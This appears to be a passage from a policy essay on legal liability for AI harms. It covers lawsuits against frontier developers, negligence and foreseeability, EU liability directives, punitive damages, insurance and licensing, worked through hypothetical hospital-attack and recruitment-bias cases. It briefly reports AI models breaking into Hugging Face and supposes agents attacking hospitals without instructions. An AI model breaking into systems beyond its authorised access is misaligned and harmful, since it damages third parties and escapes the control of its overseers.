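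The broadest case began on 12 November, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers.

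The nonprofits must show that they themselves lost money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, says they claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. That could be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Federal courts have become stricter about such arguments, which may be one reason the nonprofits chose a state court.

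Getting the order they want will be much harder. A judge would have to order five companies to stop work on a whole class of technology, which goes further than the emissions cut that the Dutch appeal judges refused to order against Shell. A narrower order, such as one against testing agents on the open internet without proper containment, would have a better chance. The California law also offers no damages, so it could not compensate families after a disaster.

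The lawsuits may still affect what companies do. Claims Journal reports that after Florida asked for its injunction, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing doesn't prove the lawsuit caused the pause. The court had not ruled on Florida's request by mid-November.

### Warnings as evidence

A negligence claim normally fails if a reasonable company could not have foreseen the harm. This defence is harder for frontier developers to use, because several of their leaders have publicly warned of disaster. The nonprofits' complaint cites such warnings, including some by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

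A general warning is fairly weak evidence about a particular disaster, because it doesn't identify what might go wrong or what would prevent it. OpenAI makes a related argument in a lawsuit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

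A defendant can be liable without foreseeing the exact sequence of events that caused the harm. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) cites a 1949 Mississippi case in which a worker was cleaning a machine with petrol in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the vapour exploded and killed the worker. The employer was liable because a fire was foreseeable, even though nobody would have predicted that a rat would start it. By the same logic, a developer that knows its model behaves erratically can foresee harm from erratic behaviour, whatever form that harm takes.

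*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) argues that some AI systems nevertheless fail the legal test of foreseeability. That may be true of a new kind of failure that nobody has seen in testing, but it is much less plausible in case A, because developers already test their models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also warns against accepting that developers can accurately predict their models' benefits but cannot predict harm.

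The families in case A would want to use the developer's internal safety tests as evidence. This creates a problem for safety, because a developer that reports such tests honestly helps future claimants sue it. The eight states already cite OpenAI's admissions about the models that broke into Hugging Face. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to test less, write vaguer reports and stop its executives from discussing catastrophe.

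A developer that stayed silent could still be liable. Courts ask what a company ought to have known as well as what it knew, so skipping an obvious test could be negligent. California's law and the EU's code of practice also require some reports. But both leave developers a lot of choice about how hard to look for dangers, and fear of lawsuits could influence that choice.

Other areas of law limit the use of evidence from safety work. US federal courts generally do not let claimants use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because allowing this would discourage repairs. Federal law also keeps the conclusions of official air accident investigations out of damages claims, although claimants can use the underlying facts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents modelled on the one NASA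 runs for aviation.

A similar compromise could work for AI. If a developer reported a near miss to a regulator, the report could be inadmissible in court, while the developer's test results remained available to claimants. Protecting the results too would encourage more honest testing, but it could leave the families in case A without the evidence they need.

### Users, other companies and the model itself

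Even if the harm was foreseeable, the developer could argue that somebody else caused it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes this defence as a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that breaks the chain of causation. If criminals used deception to get past the model's safeguards, the developer would say that the criminals alone caused the deaths.

This defence is weaker when the intervening act is the danger that the defendant should have guarded against. In 1970 Britain's highest court held that the government could be liable after young offenders escaped from their supervisors and damaged a yacht, because they were likely to do exactly that. Criminal misuse of AI agents is one of the main reasons for safeguards, so a court might well treat it the same way. The families would still have to show that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped this attack. The Paris court came close to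 presuming such a causal link in the Yves Rocher case.

Other companies might share the blame. One firm may have built the agents using the developer's model, another may have given them access to the network, and the hospital may have left old software unprotected. Many legal systems let a victim collect the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers and leave the wrongdoers to divide it among themselves. Where that rule does not apply, a family might have to sue companies in several countries and prove each one's share.

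The developer might also argue that the attackers would have used a rival's model instead. Courts rarely let a defendant who contributed to an injury escape liability because someone else might have contributed instead. But they could take the argument more seriously if the family complains that the developer failed to withhold a technology that was already widely available.

If the agents attacked without anyone's instructions, there would be no criminal to blame. The law does not treat an AI model as a person, so its conduct would probably not break the chain of causation as a human criminal's might. The developer would have to argue instead that the conduct was unforeseeable, which has become harder since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

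### Reasonable care without an accepted safe practice

*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts compare an AI developer with a prudent expert developer and examine the safeguards the defendant designed into its model. This is similar to how a surgeon accused of negligence can point to what competent surgeons normally do. The standard works reasonably well for known precautions, such as closing the accounts of customers who attack hospitals, but it is much harder to apply to a new model when experts disagree about which safeguards work, or whether any do.

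Courts can start from industry practice when deciding whether a developer was negligent, and a developer that followed the EU code or a future US standard would cite its compliance as a defence. But an entire industry can be careless. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for two barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry had not adopted radios. If every frontier developer skipped an affordable test, a court could likewise find them all negligent.

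Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later expressed negligence as a formula. A defendant should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose case A has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year. The expected harm is then 0.1% of €500 billion, or €500 million a year. A safeguard that cost €100 million a year and halved the risk would prevent €250 million of expected harm a year, so the developer should adopt it.

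If the true probability were 0.01%, the same safeguard would prevent only €25 million of expected harm, and leaving it out would be reasonable. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to tell these situations apart. After a disaster, judges and jurors may also overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand.

Another limitation of the formula is that a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still release a very dangerous model, if no affordable safeguard would make it safe. A court could decide that releasing the model at all was negligent, but it would then have to weigh the danger against all the model's benefits, which judges are poorly placed to do.

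### What the developer stands to lose

Liability encourages a company to take precautions only up to the amount it could lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls a company "judgment-proof" when its assets could not cover what it might owe. The hypothetical developer has €50 billion in assets, a tenth of the losses in case A. The table shows how this affects its incentives if the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year.

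| | If the disaster happens | Expected yearly amount | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | €500 billion | €500 million | 100% |
| Liability if claimants always win | €50 billion | €50 million | 10% |
| Liability if claimants win 40% of the time | €20 billion on average | €20 million | 4% |
| Maximum EU fine, at 3% of turnover | €900 million | €900,000 | 0.18% |

The safeguard that costs €100 million a year is therefore a good investment for society but not for the developer. Even if it removed all risk of liability, it would save the developer at most €50 million a year, or €20 million if claimants often lose.

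This calculation leaves out some reasons for caution. Executives don't want to kill people or lose their jobs. Shareholders could also lose far more than the company's assets are worth today, because the share price includes expected future profits. If investors valued the developer at €400 billion, they would lose all of that in a disaster that destroyed it. Their expected yearly loss would be €400 million, which is quite close to the expected harm. However, much of this value would disappear before the victims could collect it, so it would deter the developer more than it would compensate them.

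Trout lists other pressures that push the developer towards taking risks: a race for market share, overconfident founders, and the hope that the government will rescue an important company. A developer that thinks a rival will overtake it within months may accept a small chance of ruin. Some catastrophes would also be too large to compensate for, however much money the developer had.

### Why case B fails differently

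In case B the developer could easily pay €160 million in compensation, but nobody can identify the 20,000 people who should receive it. A court could instead order the developer to compensate every rejected applicant from the disfavoured group for the chance that the bias affected them. Each of the 520,000 would receive about €308, and the developer would pay the same total. California's Supreme Court took a somewhat similar approach in 1980, when women injured by a drug their mothers had taken could not prove which company had made it. The court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. Few people would go to court for €308, so compensating the applicants this way would need a collective claim.

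The discrimination lawsuit against Workday shows that collective claims are possible. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let it proceed on behalf of job applicants aged 40 and over across the United States. US employment law allows claims over practices that affect a group unequally, even without proof that anyone meant to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such claims low priority, but private claimants can still bring them.

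Organisations could also sue in their own name where the law allows it. Bright and colleagues report that €30,000 of the union's award against Yves Rocher was for harm to the collective interests it represents. An anti-discrimination group with a similar right to sue would not need to identify any of the 20,000 people, but it would still need data on rejection rates.

### The EU's two liability directives

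The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes several of these obstacles in case A but very few in case B. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must have national laws in place. The directive treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet, which settles for the EU the question that OpenAI is disputing in California. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

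The families in case A would have to prove that the model was defective, that someone suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm, that does not reduce the developer's liability.

The directive also helps claimants prove their claims. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

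Critics of reversed burdens of proof object that a company may have to pay because it cannot prove a negative. The concern is reasonable for a small firm with few records, but much less so for the hypothetical developer, which runs the model and can log what the agents did. The directive's presumptions also stop short of a complete reversal, since claimants must first produce some evidence.

The developer would still have defences, such as showing that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Hospitals could not use the directive to recover their own business losses, because it compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for professional purposes. The directive does not cap damages, but the developer's €50 billion remains a limit in practice.

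The directive does not help in case B. Under its recitals, discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses should not by themselves lead to liability. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to make those claims easier. The European Commission gave discrimination by recruitment software as an example when it presented the proposal in 2022.

That proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. Claimants would still have had to prove fault. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) explains that a negligence claim requires them to show that the harm was predictable and that the provider should have prevented it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect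 of agreement. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the text, objected. In case B, applicants now have to rely on equality law, which also shifts the burden of proof, but only once they present facts that suggest discrimination, and they don't have those facts.

### Strict liability and punitive damages for near misses

The American law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to hold frontier developers strictly liable even where product liability rules do not apply. US law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which can create large risks even when everyone is careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and to keeping a tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites a neighbour, however strong the cage was.

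Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide what a reasonable developer would do, and developers would have to pay for harm they could have prevented only by not releasing a model. One objection is that courts normally reserve strict liability for uncommon activities, and many millions of people use AI. Weil could answer that very few companies train frontier models, just as few people use dynamite although many live in buildings it makes possible. A legislature could settle more reliably than a court whether strict liability applies.

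Strict liability alone would not enable the hypothetical developer to pay its liability for a catastrophe. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages that would "pull forward" that liability. Courts would add them to the compensation for smaller accidents that revealed the same danger.

Suppose the weakness behind case A also causes smaller attacks, each closing one hospital for a day and doing €10 million of damage. These happen on average once every 20 years, or 50 times as often as the disaster. The developer could not pay €450 billion of the losses from the disaster, so the punitive damages for each small attack would be a fiftieth of that sum, €9 billion. If claimants always won, the developer would expect to pay €450 million a year in punitive damages and €50 million a year for the disaster itself. Together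 these equal the expected harm, so the developer would have a reason to buy the €100 million safeguard.

The method requires at least nine near misses for every disaster, because with fewer, each award would exceed the developer's assets. It also requires a court to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the same estimate that made negligence difficult to judge.

US constitutional law is another serious obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and the ratio in this example is 900 to one. In 2007 it added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's own summary of the proposal, acknowledges that current law falls short and calls the suggested changes controversial. Most European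 countries rarely or never award punitive damages.

Weil concedes that developers could focus on eliminating the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and do little about the catastrophic risk. To prevent this, Weil proposes allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the larger danger. A stronger filter against attacks on hospitals might pass this test, but a rule that merely stopped agents from mentioning hospitals would not. Judges would need considerable technical help to tell the difference.

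Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. That is a good reason to strengthen liability. But given the limits on punitive damages and the developer's assets, it is difficult to see how liability could be the main protection against a disaster as large as case A.

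### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could cover the €450 billion that the developer does not have. At a yearly accident probability of 0.1%, a fair premium would be €450 million, or 1.5% of the developer's turnover, which it could afford. If the insurer charged less to developers with better safeguards, the premium would also encourage precautions every year, before any accident.

The nuclear industry provides a precedent. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes that frontier developers should have strict liability for critical AI accidents, with compulsory insurance and a cap set well above what they could pay themselves. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims would claim only against the developer and would not have to work out which company in the chain was to blame. However, the developer's customers would have less reason to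 be careful. US nuclear operators buy insurance individually and also contribute to a shared pool after a large accident. Together, these provide about $16 billion, which would cover only a small fraction of the losses in case A.

Private insurers are unlikely to offer anything close to €450 billion. Trout and colleagues think insurers that cooperate could offer businesses AI cover worth billions by 2030. For the largest disasters, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government support. But even if five developers as rich as the hypothetical one pledged everything they owned to a mutual, they would cover only half the losses.

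Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout argues that it reduces harm overall only if insurers do enough to monitor and influence the companies they cover. The 2025 paper recommends a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophic risks, encourages a specialised insurer and bars developers from relying on an insurer they own alone, since the money would still come from the developer. Trout works for a company that insures AI and would probably benefit from the proposal, but the proposal is more demanding than a general duty to buy insurance.

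Insurers have improved safety before, by founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Its standards helped to define safe equipment, and a similar body for AI could give courts some of the accepted practice they lack. But electrical fires were common enough to learn from, whereas an insurer would have to price case A without having seen one. The fair premium would rise tenfold to €4.5 billion if the yearly probability were 1% instead of 0.1%.

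Insurers also do not yet seem to understand the risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a single fault could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

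Governments may have to cover the largest losses. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001, and the following year the US Congress created a programme to share insurers' losses from future attacks. A similar guarantee for AI would compensate more victims, but it would transfer part of the risk from developers to taxpayers. This could further weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm, unless each paid a fee based on its own safety record.

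### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a regulator decides whether a model is safe enough before the developer trains or releases it, so this safeguard does not depend on whether the developer could pay for a disaster. In 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a duty to regulate extinction risk, and licensing would be one way to fulfil it.

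The regulator would still need to know what "safe enough" means, so licensing does not avoid the difficulty courts have with reasonable care. But in a negligence case, unclear evidence usually helps the developer because the claimant has to prove fault. A licensing law could instead require the developer to show that the risk was acceptable, and allow the regulator to refuse permission if the developer did not.

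Opponents say that licences slow down useful products and favour companies that can afford large compliance teams. If licences were required only above a threshold based on a model's abilities, most small firms would be exempt, though a small company with an exceptionally dangerous model would rightly need one. Delay would still hurt hospitals that could use a better model to diagnose patients. Developers might also move their training to a country that does not require licences, leaving other governments to control access to the finished model.

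A licence could also help in case B. A regulator could make a bias test a condition of selling the model for recruitment, set the largest acceptable difference in rejection rates and publish the results. Rejected applicants would not have to prove anything, but anyone already harmed would still need a separate way to claim compensation.
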